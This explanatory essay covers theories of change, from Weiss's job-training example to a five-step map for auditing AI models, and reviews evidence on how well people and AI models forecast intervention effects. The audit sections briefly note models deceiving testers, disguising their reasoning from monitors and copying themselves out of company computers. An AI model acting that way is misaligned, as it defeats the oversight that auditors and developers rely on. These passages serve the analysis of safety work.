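# Theories of change for AI safety interventions: plausibility, chain length and the evidence for each step

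## What a theory of change is

A theory of change is an explicit account of the causal steps by which people expect a piece of work to reach its goal. Evaluators call the work an *intervention*, which can be almost any deliberate attempt to change something, such as a law, a training course or a research project. Charities, aid agencies and government departments write theories of change when they plan an intervention or decide whether to pay for it, and often return to them afterwards to find out why it worked or didn't. A theory of change usually takes the form of a diagram of boxes joined by arrows, with text explaining why each step should lead to the next. The UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), the guidance for British civil servants who evaluate policy, places writing a theory of change at the start of any evaluation.

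### The parts of the map

Most versions have five kinds of box. Take a programme to help people stop smoking. Its *inputs* are the resources it uses, such as money, rooms and counsellors. Its *activities* are the work it does, in this case counselling sessions. Its *outputs* are what that work directly produces, such as the number of sessions completed and the number of people who now know some ways to break the habit. Its *outcomes* are the resulting changes in what people do, such as some of them giving up cigarettes. Its *final impact* is the change that matters for its own sake, which here is less heart disease.

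An important difference between outputs and outcomes is who controls them. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) places outputs within the control of the team that runs the intervention. Outcomes depend on other people's decisions. For example, a counsellor can make sure that a stop-smoking session takes place, but the client decides whether to quit. Labels vary between guides (the Magenta Book's diagram folds activities into inputs), so it is safer to look at what a box contains than at its heading.

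Each arrow in the diagram is a *causal step*, the claim that one state of affairs will bring about the next. Most steps depend on *assumptions*, which are conditions outside the intervention that must hold for the step to work. For example, smokers who learn how to quit may still fail if everyone they live with smokes. The UK Government wants evaluators to write down these assumptions and the strength of the evidence for each, and suggests also listing reasons why a step might not happen.

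Final impact is always measured against the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without the intervention. Some smokers on the programme would have given up anyway, so they do not count towards its impact. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so evaluators estimate it. The best-known way is to use a control group of similar people who do not receive the intervention. Where evaluators cannot form one, they may have to reason about what would probably have happened.

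The *conditional probability* of an event is its probability given that some other event has happened, and P(B | A) means the probability of B given A. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people sign up for the smoking programme, 40 finish it, and 10 of those 40 give up smoking. A person who signs up has a 10 percent chance of both finishing and giving up, but once they have finished, their chance of giving up is 25 percent. Anyone judging the single arrow from finishing to giving up needs the 25 percent. The *plausibility* of a step is this conditional probability, the chance that the step works given that all the earlier ones have.

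### Where the idea came from

Nobody seems to know who first used the phrase "theory of change". *TOC Origins*, an undated history from a website devoted to the method, traces the idea to a four-level model for evaluating training from the late 1950s. The idea became recognisable about a decade later in programme evaluation, the study of whether social programmes work. The American evaluator Edward Suchman wrote about programmes' theories in 1967. By 1971 the US Agency for International Development had training materials for the "logical framework", a planning tool that many aid agencies later required.

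Carol Weiss, an American scholar of education and policy, developed the idea further in a 1972 book. She described this work in a 1997 chapter, which was reprinted with a commentary by Patricia Rogers (2007) in *Theory-Based Evaluation*. In the book's example, teachers visited their pupils at home, and Weiss drew several routes from the visits to better reading. A teacher who understood a child's home might teach in more familiar terms. Parents who learned what the school expected might help with homework. A visit might also reveal a health problem. Weiss urged evaluators to collect data on the links in these routes as well as on reading scores.

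The phrase "theory of change" caught on in 1995. The Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation, ran a group on comprehensive community initiatives, programmes that tried to improve services, housing and job prospects in one poor neighbourhood all at once. Evaluators had tended to measure results such as school attendance and unemployment. But unemployment in a neighbourhood also changes when factories close or new residents arrive, so a change in the rate shows little about its cause. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), her paper for the group's book, Weiss objected that past evaluations could not explain how or why effects came about, or why they failed to. She proposed getting the people who ran a programme to spell out their assumptions in fine detail, then gathering evidence on each one to see where the chain broke. "In a sense, all policy is theory," she wrote, because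 every policy rests on a claim that doing one thing will lead to another.

The book was warmly received, although Weiss had expected it to be obscure. Evaluators were slower to put its ideas into practice. She and a graduate student looked through about thirty evaluations with at least some claim to a theory and found that many had collected no data on the theory's crucial parts. By 2007, according to Rogers, many funders wanted a diagram of this kind with every proposal.

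### The job-training example

Weiss's example in the 1995 paper is a training course for disadvantaged young people. It teaches trade skills and work habits, such as arriving on time and getting on with a supervisor. The goal is to get the trainees into work and so keep them away from crime, drugs and dependence on welfare. Weiss broke the path from training to a job, which could be described as a single step, into fifteen steps that fall into four groups.

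| Stage | What has to happen | Where it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the course | Training for attractive occupations exists in places that young people can reach; they hear of it; they sign up; they attend regularly; stipends, and perhaps child care, are there for those who need them | Recruitment is difficult; many trainees drop out, and others attend erratically |
| Learning | Trainers teach marketable skills well; they turn up regularly and give helpful counsel; trainees learn the lessons; they absorb the knowledge and take the values to heart | The teaching is poor |
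| Finding a job | Trainees look for work; jobs with adequate pay exist in the trades they have learned; employers hire them | The skills do not match the job market, or employers do not want the trainees |
| Keeping the job | Trainees perform well; employers support them; they stay and become regular workers with good earnings | Many leave within a short time |

The list mixes causal steps with assumptions. One causal step is that young people will look for work once they have the skills, and the course can influence this. The list also assumes that decently paid jobs exist in the right trades. Trainers can't make that true, and if it is false, even a successful course won't lead to those jobs.

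Because the chain can break in so many places, Weiss was not surprised that such courses usually achieve little. She wrote that in the best cases the employment rate is perhaps 5 to 10 percent higher among participants than among non-participants. Policy circles hailed one welfare-to-work programme in San Diego as a great success because, after two years, about 6 percent more of its participants than of the control group had jobs. By five years, some of the difference had faded. The control group provides an estimate of what would have happened without the programme, but it does not show which link failed for the participants the programme did not help. Weiss offers no data on the individual links in San Diego, so her explanation of the small effect is a reasonable guess.

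The city may also have gained less than the participants did. Weiss's point about neighbourhood programmes applies here. If the number of jobs stays the same, the people a programme helps may take jobs that would otherwise have gone to others. Comparing participants with a control group would not reveal this, and could exaggerate the benefit if members of the control group were among those displaced.

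### Failure of delivery and failure of theory

A course like this may disappoint because the organisers didn't deliver what they planned. Perhaps trainers were often absent and half the class had left by the third week. This is a *failure of delivery*, or implementation failure in the vocabulary that Weiss credits to Suchman. In a *failure of theory*, the activities take place as planned but the expected effects don't follow.

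The course is based on the belief that young people are out of work mainly because they lack skills and good working habits. Weiss lists other possible causes: too few entry-level jobs with any prospects, a lack of transport or child care, or illegal work that pays better for less effort. If one of these is the main cause, even a perfectly run course will change little, and paying for better trainers will not help. If the course instead fails because of poor delivery, such as a bad timetable, the theory has not yet had a fair test, and the funder may abandon a good idea.

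Both failures can occur in the same programme. Weiss's 1997 chapter describes Cohen and Rice's evaluation of a scheme that involved parents in preventing drug and alcohol abuse among teenagers. The organisers found parents hard to engage, which was a problem of delivery. But even the parents who attended did not believe that their children's friends used drugs, so they did not monitor the friendships, and better attendance alone would not have changed that.

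Telling the two apart requires evidence about the middle steps of the chain, and many evaluations have little of it. Weiss cites a study of an American school programme that taught children heart-healthy eating. The researchers recorded how much of the material teachers covered and how far they altered it, then compared this with what the children knew and intended to eat. She praised it as a study of delivery, but it did not examine the psychological changes through which the lessons were meant to alter behaviour, so it could not test the theory.

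### Logic models, plans and forecasts

Many documents called a "theory of change" are closer to a *logic model*, a row of boxes from inputs to impacts joined by unexplained arrows. Rogers considers this a good start for an organisation that has only ever thought about its activities, but of little use to anyone who wants to copy or improve the programme. Her example of an explained arrow, taken from the evaluators Pawson and Tilley, concerns security cameras in car parks. Cameras might reduce theft by helping the police catch thieves or by scaring them off, among other mechanisms. The boxes at either end are the same, but the mechanism affects how the programme should be run, since dummy cameras might deter thieves for a while, whereas catching them requires somebody to watch the screens.

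Usage is not settled. Weiss thought the two ideas were much the same, as long as "theory" means only the professional reasoning behind a programme. The UK Government treats the diagram as a picture of a fuller theory. The important point is that the reasons are given, either in the diagram or in an accompanying text.

Unlike a theory of change, a *project plan* only lists what a team will do, by what date and with what money. The team can complete every item without changing anything outside its own organisation. A *forecast* is a judgement of how likely a result is. A forecaster may put the chance that a bill becomes law at 30 percent and give no reasons, whereas a theory of change supplies the reasons and often has no numbers. A theory of change can also yield a forecast if someone assigns a conditional probability to each arrow.

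### Why AI safety work relies on such maps

People who work on AI safety have a particular need for theories of change, because they can seldom count their successes. An evaluator of a job-training course can count how many trainees have jobs two years later. The harm that AI safety work aims to prevent may be rare or far in the future, and some of it might never have happened anyway. A year without a disaster is therefore poor evidence that, for example, outside audits of AI models before release have made one less likely, and there is no control group for comparison. Weiss faced a milder version of this problem in neighbourhood programmes, where evaluators could not assign people at random. She argued in 1997 that an evaluator who can show each small step from inputs to outcomes has a causal explanation within reach "for all practical purposes", even though such a study cannot rule out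 every rival explanation. In AI safety, that method covers less of the chain. Evaluators of a stop-smoking programme can finish their work once people have quit, because medical researchers established long ago that quitting prevents disease and death. An evaluator of AI audits can check whether a company changed its conduct, but has no comparable research to show how much harm the change prevents.

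## Drawing the map for an AI safety intervention

A theory of change describes events in the order they should happen, from the work to the result, but it is easier to draw in the opposite order. Breuer, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Using theory of change to design and evaluate public health interventions*, describe this method, *backward mapping*, as starting with the long-term outcome and then working out which changes have to come before it. People who start from their own activity tend to ask what good it might do, and they can nearly always think of something. If they start from the harm instead, they have to ask what would prevent it, and that may be somebody else's work.

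### Working backwards from the harm

Suppose a group independent of AI developers wants to audit models before their release by testing them for dangerous abilities or tendencies.

The group's final aim, less harm from AI, is too vague to work back from because no single decision would bring it about, so it is more useful to start with a particular harm. Suppose criminals use a newly released model to break into hospital computers, and patients die when the systems fail. The company could have prevented this by holding the model back, selling it only to customers it had checked, or adding a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking. Senior managers usually make that decision, although a regulator with the right legal powers could force it on them. The managers would act only if they believed, before the release date, that the model could do this kind of damage. An auditor's test results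 might convince them, but to get those results the auditor needs access to the model and tests good enough to reveal the ability. The group's own work enters the map only at this step.

Working backwards also reveals other ways to prevent the harm. For example, hospitals could fix the flaws in their software, so the attack would fail whatever the company did. A funder can compare that option with auditing before committing to either.

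Read forwards, the map for auditing has five causal steps. It begins with a model that already has a dangerous property.

1. The auditors get access to the model in time.
2. Their tests detect the dangerous property.
3. The developer or a regulator accepts the finding.
4. The developer delays the release or changes the safeguards, by choice or on a regulator's orders.
5. The delay or the new safeguards prevent serious harm that would otherwise have occurred.

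The auditors' report is the output, and it comes between steps 2 and 3. Other people's decisions matter before that point too, because the developer has to grant access.

This chain is a simplified version of one in Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023). Apollo tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and for *misalignment*, meaning goals or tendencies that differ from what the developers intended. The paper describes five kinds of audit. The five steps above cover testing a model and deciding whether to release it, but audits can also examine training plans, a company's security, or how companies and regulators make decisions.

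### Questioning each arrow

The next task after drawing the arrows is to identify what each one depends on and how it could fail. Apollo Research lists eight assumptions and eight limits of auditing, most of which apply to a particular step.

Auditors' access depends on the company. In 2023 Apollo Research saw general goodwill towards audits at the leading developers, but it expected friction as models became both riskier and more profitable to release. Its theory therefore assumes that the law will eventually require outside audits. It also assumes that only a handful of organisations can build the most powerful models, since auditors would struggle to reach every developer if anyone could build them. Auditing "in time" depends on further assumptions. An audit after training is too late if the model has already copied itself out of the company's computers. If future models keep learning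 after release, a single audit before release will not cover what they learn later.

Detection is difficult because auditors mostly test how a model behaves. These tests can show that a dangerous ability is present but can't show that it is absent, because the tester may have used the wrong method to draw it out. Developers may also train their models to pass, directly or indirectly. Even if nobody does this, Apollo Research notes, releasing only the models that pass every test may let through the ones that are best at deceiving testers. One remedy is to keep some tests secret and use them rarely, since frequent use would bring the same problem back. Tests that miss some flaws are still worth running, because finding others reduces the risk.

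Whether anyone accepts a finding depends partly on the auditor's financial incentives. An auditor with only a few large customers has a reason not to upset them. Apollo Research compares this with financial auditing before the 2008 crisis and would prefer regulators to choose the auditors. A company might also agree that its model did something alarming in a test but deny that the model would do so in ordinary use.

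A company can accept a finding and still release the model. Auditors in 2023 could only make recommendations, and Apollo Research saw little point in audits that changed nothing. It also admitted that auditors could often say that a model was unsafe but not how to fix it. In such cases, an expensive delay may be the only option.

The last arrow depends on what would have happened without the audit. Suppose the company adds a filter because of the audit. Its own testers might have found the problem a week later, a rival might release an equally capable model without a filter, or the criminals might have failed anyway. In any of these cases the audit would have prevented nothing, even though all the earlier steps had worked. Apollo Research partly addresses the case of internal testers by arguing that they may be lenient because they don't want colleagues to see them as slowing things down.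 The rival is a harder problem, unless auditors can test its models too.

### Other routes, including harmful ones

An audit can also reduce harm without changing a release. One of the indirect routes in Apollo Research's theory is through research on *alignment*, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Good tests let researchers try an alignment technique, check whether the model still deceives people, and try again. Without them, researchers would have to succeed at the first attempt, because the first sign that a technique has failed might be a catastrophe.

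Another route is regulation. If auditors demonstrated that a model could hack better than any human, policymakers might require safety measures for every developer. A third route works even if the audit finds nothing, because a company that expects an audit may take more care while training the model.

These routes share steps, so having several adds less protection than it would if they were independent. The main, research and regulation routes all need auditors to get access and their tests to work, so a failure at either step would block all three. The route through greater caution could still work until companies noticed that the tests were easy to pass.

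The map should also include any *backfire*, a route by which the work increases the harm it was meant to reduce. For audits, the obvious one is false confidence. The auditors find nothing, the company announces that its model has passed, and customers and regulators take this as proof of safety and use the model where they would otherwise have been more careful. This can happen even if the auditors are honest and competent, because their tests cannot prove that a danger is absent. Apollo Research adds that companies might use audits as a fig leaf, neglect their own safety work, or point to the auditors to escape liability after an accident.

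It nevertheless predicts that auditing will be "strongly net positive", provided auditors communicate carefully and their methods improve. It gives no data to support this and has a conflict of interest, although it raises the objections itself.

People can disagree about which arrows count as backfire. Apollo Research says that effective audits would make AI a less risky investment and so attract more money to it, and treats this as a benefit. Someone who thinks AI is already developing too fast would count the same arrow as a harm.

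### The gap between a report and a decision

A common fault in these maps is to stop at publication. Aidan Alexander's 2023 guide for Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that trains people to start charities, gives the example of a research group whose unspoken theory of change is to review the literature, find useful insights and publish them. Such a group could produce many widely cited papers and make no difference to anyone. Alexander compares this with a real charity's diagram, which continues through money moved, new projects and hires to happier lives. He considers it a definite improvement, but notes that it leaves out the steps in which organisations that receive the research understand it, value it and use it to change what they do.

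A map for an AI safety evaluation might list testing a model, writing up the results and publishing them. To complete the map, the team has to name the person who will read the report, the decision that person faces and the date of that decision. A report published a month after the model's release can't affect that release, however good it is. Naming the reader can also change the work. For example, the team might ask the company to agree, before testing starts, which manager will receive the results and which results would delay the release.

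Alexander's model of a good map comes from an immunisation programme in India that kept vaccination camps reliably open and gave incentives to people who used them. Its staff could check almost every step by visiting the camps, verifying that the incentives had arrived, counting the children who came back for boosters and asking parents whether they trusted the camps. An audit group can also check every step but its last, for example by recording how long before release it got access and what the company did about each finding.

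### How much detail to draw

Charity Entrepreneurship recommends keeping a map as tight as possible. The map of its own training programme omits the operations staff, although the programme could not run without them. But Alexander warns that people tend to leave out too much.

A reasonable test for splitting an arrow is whether it would change what anyone does. A company accepting a finding and acting on it are worth drawing as two steps, because the company's safety team may believe the auditors while its chief executive wants to release the model anyway. Better evidence would not solve that problem, but legal powers might. Detection could also become three steps: choosing the right tests, getting the model to show what it can do, and reading the results correctly. The auditors need that much detail to improve their work, but a funder choosing between an audit and a campaign for a new law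 probably doesn't. Breuer and colleagues suggest that authors with a complex map publish a summary diagram and put the full version in an appendix.

Two people can draw the same audit with three steps or with nine without disagreeing about anything. Weiss's fifteen steps showed more of the places where the job-training course could fail, but did not make it less likely to work. *Chain length*, the number of causal steps between the activity and the final impact, therefore means little unless the level of detail is also known. Anyone comparing two projects by chain length has to draw both at the same level of detail first.

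### How AI safety researchers state their theories

Most theories of change are shorter than Apollo's. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers about 70 lines of research and gives a theory of change for most of them, often in one or two sentences. Four of its entries are paraphrased below.

| Line of research | Theory of change in the review | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
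| Testing models for knowledge of biological and chemical weapons | Tracking this knowledge shows when models could help someone to build a weapon, "allowing for timely intervention" | Who intervenes, and how |
| Testing the abilities of models more generally | Developers and regulators learn which security measures are already necessary | Whether they adopt the measures |
| Breaking a model's internal activity into simple components | Researchers use the components to identify deception and other misbehaviour | What anyone does about a deceptive model |
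| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | Supervisors notice misalignment before it leads to a harmful output | What the supervisors do next |

All four are fairly clear about how researchers would detect a problem and vague about what happens afterwards, the gap Alexander describes. The entry on written reasoning does state an assumption, which is that monitoring works only if the text reflects how the model reached its answer and training does not teach the model to disguise its reasoning. The entry for "iterative alignment", the repeated adjustment of models to improve their output, consists mostly of assumptions, for example that deception is hard for a model that has never practised it.

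The reviewers wrote these summaries, spending about two hours on each entry, and say they are not specialists in most of the topics. The researchers themselves may have thought further ahead.

In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a report for the research organisation FAR AI, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. In one question, McLean asked which activity would do most to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster), what the activity's theory of change was, and whether it could backfire.

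Seven people emphasised regulation, and the most common proposal was to require safety tests before release. The reasoning was close to Apollo's. A test could catch a dangerous model before it did any damage. This would alert people to the danger and give researchers a model on which to develop safer systems. Ajeya Cotra, one of the experts, described more of the intermediate steps. She hoped that tests on current models would show a trend towards danger a few generations ahead, while developers still had time to respond. Ideally, developers would already have written down how they would respond, such as by improving their security and informing particular people in government. A written plan makes the step from accepting a finding to acting on it more definite, though a company can still break the plan.

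Some of the experts also described how regulation could fail or backfire. Ben Cottier thought it might slow careful countries and let a reckless one build human-level AI first. David Krueger doubted passing a law would be enough, and pointed to speed limits, which many drivers ignore.

Richard Ngo, who favoured basic scientific research on AI, declined to give a theory of change. "I can make up answers to this, but I mostly try not to," he told McLean. He thought that understanding helps in ways nobody can predict, and that the history of science is full of failed plans and accidental discoveries. A handful of interviewees thought the field spends too much time on theories of impact.

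Ngo's argument is reasonable for basic research, where people asked for a detailed map may just invent the steps. It is much weaker for an audit, which aims at a particular decision by a particular company. Even "understanding helps" is a causal claim that people can dispute. McLean had worried that a better understanding of AI would mainly help developers build more powerful systems sooner, and came to agree with Ngo only during the interviews.

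### Whether drawing maps helps

The best evidence for mapping would come from comparing projects that drew a map with similar projects that did not. Two reviews of evaluation practice could not make that comparison because they included only cases that claimed to use a theory. They examined what people did with the theory.

Coryn and colleagues (2011) compared 45 evaluations from a twenty-year period with the recommendations of the method's leading theorists. According to Breuer and colleagues, the review found that the evaluators had made no meaningful use of the theory in choosing their questions or in planning, carrying out and interpreting their work.

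Breuer and colleagues found 62 papers on public health programmes that used the phrase "theory of change". Of these, 44 showed or described the theory itself. Forty of the 44 included the long-term goal but only seven included assumptions, so readers of most of them could not have questioned the arrows in the way described above. Only two of the 62 papers described using the theory to choose measures for monitoring a running programme, and only four identified a place where the theory had broken down. None combined a theory of change with a randomised trial. Some teams may have done more than they reported, and the search ended in 2013, but Breuer and colleagues suspected that many of the maps were superficial.

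One explanation is that people draw maps to please funders. Valters (2014), in *Theories of Change in International Development*, studied how The Asia Foundation, a development organisation, used the method from day to day. Staff often found the process helpful because it gave them more freedom to explain and analyse their programmes. But it also produced top-down accounts that, according to Valters, reflected donors' interests more than the lives of the people affected. He warned that the process could create an illusion of critical thinking, and he partly blamed donors' power over the organisations they fund.

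The same problem could arise in AI safety. Arb Research's review lists the grant-maker Coefficient Giving as a funder of several lines of research, and Coefficient Giving also paid for the review. A team that marks the weakest arrow on its map may give its main funder a reason not to fund it.

Evaluators raise other complaints in *Theories of Change in Reality* (Koleros, Adrien and Tyrrell, 2024), a collection of short essays by nearly 30 of them. According to the foreword, several contributors found that diagrams tend to leave out unintended consequences, and others had met resistance to the method or seen little use of it. Mary Tangelder's essay is called "How to ensure no-one uses your theory of change". These are experienced people's opinions rather than measurements, but they fit the counts in the public health review.

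Several contributors also want to move beyond straight lines of boxes and arrows. In the five-step audit, for example, developers who learn what auditors test for may train their models to pass, so a successful audit can make detection harder the following year. To show this, the map needs an arrow from the published findings back to how developers train the next model.

Most of the evidence that mapping helps comes from people describing their own work. Charity Entrepreneurship taught the method to others for years before it put its own map on its website. While drawing the map, it noticed that several of its signs of success relied on funders making good decisions. Its new charities were winning grants, but weak charities can win grants too. This strengthened its case for the outside evaluations it had already planned. A map takes so little work that one such discovery could justify drawing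 it. But no comparison shows that organisations with a map achieve more, so funders have little reason to treat a map as a mark of quality.

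## What makes a causal step plausible, and how well people judge it

In step 4 of the audit example, a developer that has accepted the auditors' finding delays the release or changes the safeguards. The step's plausibility is the chance that this happens given that steps 1 to 3 have worked, so an estimate should leave out doubts about access or the quality of the tests, which belong to earlier steps. A company that has let auditors in and believed them is also probably more cautious than most, and so more likely to act than a company picked at random.

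### What people mistake for plausibility

A step can seem likely just because it is easy to picture. Car makers recall models with faulty brakes, so people can readily imagine an AI company holding back a dangerous model. But regulators in many countries can order a car recall, and an AI company may face no such authority. Vivid detail can also make a step seem more likely than it is. A story in which the chief executive reads the report the night before and postpones the launch is more gripping than the claim that the company delays, but it can't be more probable, because it is only one way the company might delay.

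The value of a result is also separate from how plausible it is. If a delay would save a thousand lives, that is a good reason to seek one, but it makes a delay more likely only if the people who decide know and care about those lives.

Two people can find a step equally plausible while having very different amounts of evidence. Suppose one person puts step 4 at 50 percent because she knows nothing about the company. Another also says 50 percent, but he has seen the company respond to 40 similar findings and act on 20 of them. (These numbers, like all those for the audit example, are invented.) One more refusal should move her estimate much further than his. Ignoring how much evidence is behind an estimate can make people too hopeful. One reason, according to *How Do Policymakers Update*, a paper on how officials respond to research, is that pilot programmes run by charities often show larger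 but less certain effects, and the same programmes often do worse on a larger scale.

### Grounds for judging a step

A step is easier to believe if somebody can explain how it works. For example, engineers can describe how a filter recognises and blocks a request for help with hacking. For step 4, the explanation might be that a written company policy forbids release above a certain level of danger, and that a particular manager enforces it. A known mechanism shows that the step can happen, but not how often it does.

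When a step depends on someone's decision, that person needs both the means and a motive to make it. A chief executive, for example, has the authority to stop a release but may have promised investors a launch this quarter.

The record of similar steps helps in estimating how often a step succeeds, but it can be hard to decide which steps are similar enough to count. Few outside audits of AI models have taken place. Medicine and aviation have a much longer record of safety findings, but companies in those industries answer to powerful regulators. An estimate might start from that longer record and then adjust for the weaker regulation of AI.

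Even a step with a good record elsewhere may fail in a new place. In *Will This Policy Work for You?* (2012), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright discusses how to use good studies of a policy to predict whether it will work where someone now wants to use it. She uses the term *support factors* for the other conditions a cause needs to produce its effect. A smoke alarm, for example, saves lives only if the battery works and someone in the house can hear it. In a theory of change, support factors appear among the assumptions.

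For step 4 they include enough time before the launch, engineers who are free to work on the problem, and perhaps no rival about to release a similar model. Cartwright and Stegenga suggest that anyone considering a policy should also ask whether its enemies will sabotage it. In an AI company, a sales team that has promised customers a launch date has a reason to argue against delay.

### Necessary, sufficient and contributing causes

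Most causes in a theory of change are *contributing* causes. They help bring about the effect when the right support factors are present, although the effect might also come about another way. They are neither *sufficient* causes, which always bring about their effect, nor *necessary* causes, without which the effect cannot happen.

An accepted finding is a contributing cause of delay, but it is neither sufficient nor necessary. The company can accept the finding and release the model anyway. It might also delay without the finding, because its own staff find the same problem or because the software isn't ready. If a reliably enforced law barred the release of any model that failed an audit, a failed audit would be sufficient for a delay.

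Showing that a step is necessary for an outcome doesn't show how likely the outcome is once the step is taken. People sometimes argue that testing must be worth funding because nobody can fix a danger they don't know about. That reason is true, but it doesn't establish how often people who learn of a danger go on to fix it. Similarly, the auditors need access to the model to run their tests, but they may still find nothing even with full access.

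### Whether the developer would bear the cost

Suppose a month's delay would cost the company $50 million in lost sales, and the auditors have convinced its managers that releasing the model as it stands carries a 5 percent chance of an incident costing $400 million in damages and lost customers. The expected loss from releasing now is $20 million, which is less than the cost of the delay, so a company that cared only about its own money would release the model.

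Now suppose a filter costing $5 million would cut the chance of an incident from 5 percent to 1 percent. The same company would add it, because it would save an expected $16 million. The managers believe the auditors in both cases, and only the cost of acting on the finding differs. Deaths in hospitals affect this calculation only to the extent that they lead to court judgments, drive away customers or trouble the managers' consciences.

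The distinction also helps in putting a number on the step. Suppose that 30 percent of accepted findings have a cheap fix, and developers act on 90 percent of those. The other 70 percent require an expensive delay, which developers accept only 20 percent of the time. The plausibility of step 4 is then

(0.3 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.2) = 0.41,

or 41 percent. Splitting the estimate shows where an improvement might come from. Apollo Research admitted that auditors often cannot say how to fix an unsafe model. If they learned to suggest cheap fixes for half of their findings, the figure would rise to 55 percent. A fine for releasing a model that had failed an audit would work on the 20 percent instead.

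Some of the developers in the 41 percent would have acted without an audit. Step 5 of the five-step map already corrects for this by counting only harm that would otherwise have occurred, so subtracting those developers here would make the same correction twice.

### How well people predict what interventions do

The 90 and 20 percent figures are guesses, and a funder would like to know how far to trust such guesses. Researchers have tested people's judgement by asking them to predict the results of experiments. Much of this work concerns *nudges*, which are small changes, such as a reminder or a simpler letter, meant to alter behaviour without forbidding anything or changing financial incentives much.

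In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) collected all the randomised trials run by two of the largest government nudge teams in the United States, 126 trials covering 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, against 8.7 points in comparable trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, which small trials made worse. Researchers and journals tend to publish trials that find a clear effect, and in a small trial only a large effect looks clear. Differences between the nudges explain most of the rest.

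In the 2020 working paper of the study, DellaVigna and Linos also reported predictions from 237 people, including academics, students and government staff. The median forecast for the government trials was 4 points, almost three times the true figure. Researchers who had never run a field experiment gave a median of 5 points, and those who had run at least five gave 3.5. The 28 forecasters who worked in nudge teams came closest, with 1.95, but they predicted only 3.3 points for the journal trials, which was much too low.

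DellaVigna and Linos suggest that each group relied too heavily on the results it usually saw. Academics read journals, where failures are scarce, while a nudge team sees all its own trials. People who judge a step in AI safety by the record of similar steps could make the same mistake. Someone who knows audits mainly from published success stories will probably expect too much of step 4. A former employee who watched managers set aside a dozen internal warnings may judge that company more accurately but other companies less accurately.

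Forecasters did worse still in an experiment on exercise. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), Milkman, Gromet and colleagues tested 54 four-week digital programmes, designed by 30 scientists working in small teams, on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Forty-five percent of the programmes produced a statistically significant increase in weekly gym visits, ranging from 9 to 27 percent. The most effective programme gave people a tiny reward for returning after a missed workout. Only 8 percent of the programmes still had a measurable effect after the four weeks.

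Outside judges could not predict which programmes would do best. Their forecasts were also 9.1 times too optimistic, according to a paper that Shaywitz (2022) quotes in *Beware of the Expert Fallacy, But Don’t Fall Into The Cynicism Trap*. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compares the forecasts of 90 of these judges, who worked for behavioural science companies, with the rule of predicting no effect for every programme. The rule did at least as well as the judges, even though almost half the programmes worked.

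Luck partly explains the failure to pick the winners, though not the optimism. With about 1,100 people per programme, some of the final ranking was due to chance, which nobody could have predicted. For this reason, Duckworth and Milkman (2022) advise researchers in *A guide to megastudies* to adjust the winner's measured effect downwards.

Experts did much better at predicting the results of an experiment on motivation. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, studied 15 ways of getting people to work harder at a simple task, some of which used money, with about 550 people in each version. They showed 208 academic experts the results of three other versions, then asked them to predict these 15. The average of the experts' forecasts came close to the results and beat 96 percent of the individual forecasts, because many of the individual errors cancelled out. The three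 known results may also have helped by showing the experts how much effort people put in under ordinary conditions. Experts as a group beat non-experts at predicting how large the effects would be, but not at ranking the 15 versions. Accuracy was unrelated to the experts' academic rank or citations.

The broadest evidence comes from *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), which analysed 53,298 forecasts of 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters again overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics were more accurate than other people, but expertise in the particular field made no difference. People who were more confident in their forecasts tended to be less accurate. *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* studied forecasts about a programme that turned out to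 have no effect. It found that people who called themselves experts were especially slow to accept new information that the programme did not work.

For step 4, these results support showing several people some real cases, asking each of them separately, and averaging their answers without giving extra weight to the most confident. They don't provide a standard discount. The gym forecasts were nine times too high and the nudge forecasts about three times too high, but both were forecasts of the size of an effect. A 41 percent chance that a company will act is a probability, so dividing it by three or nine would be arbitrary.

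### AI models as forecasters

AI models now do well at the same kind of task. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the plans that economists had registered before their studies, nearly all of which were randomised trials. The models had to predict the results without searching the web. Vivalt used papers whose results came out after each model's training data ended, and checked whether any had leaked earlier. The full sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

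The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Vivalt measured its errors in standard deviations, a unit based on how much an outcome varies from person to person. The median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a simple rule that predicted the average effect in the other papers. GPT-6 Astra also clearly beat the rule of always predicting no effect, which the gym forecasters failed to do. The model and the forecasters answered different questions, so their results aren't directly comparable.

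The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80 percent of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained the result between 75 and 83 percent of the time, and wider ranges generally went with larger errors. A funder could therefore learn something from a model's stated uncertainty, whereas a person's confidence may be misleading. But the sample favoured studies with detailed plans, which may be the easiest to predict, and few theories of change describe a step as precisely as an economist's trial plan.

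Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, ran a test closer to technical AI research. They had AI models propose changes to working machine-learning programs, made the changes, and asked five models to predict the new scores. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether the score would rise or fall for 82 percent of the 269 ideas. Its forecasts accounted for about half of the variation in the results, but its accuracy varied greatly between tasks.

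Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes, since the ideas that moved the score furthest had received more modest forecasts. But any sensible forecaster who is unsure will show this pattern, because caution pulls forecasts towards the middle. Someone choosing which idea to try sees the forecast first and needs to know how the result is likely to compare with it. For Opus 5.5, a rough estimate comes from dividing the paper's figure for the share of variation explained (0.49) by the slope of the forecasts against the results (0.61). This gives about 0.8, which means that on average the score moved about four-fifths as far as the model had predicted, so its forecasts were slightly too bold for this purpose.

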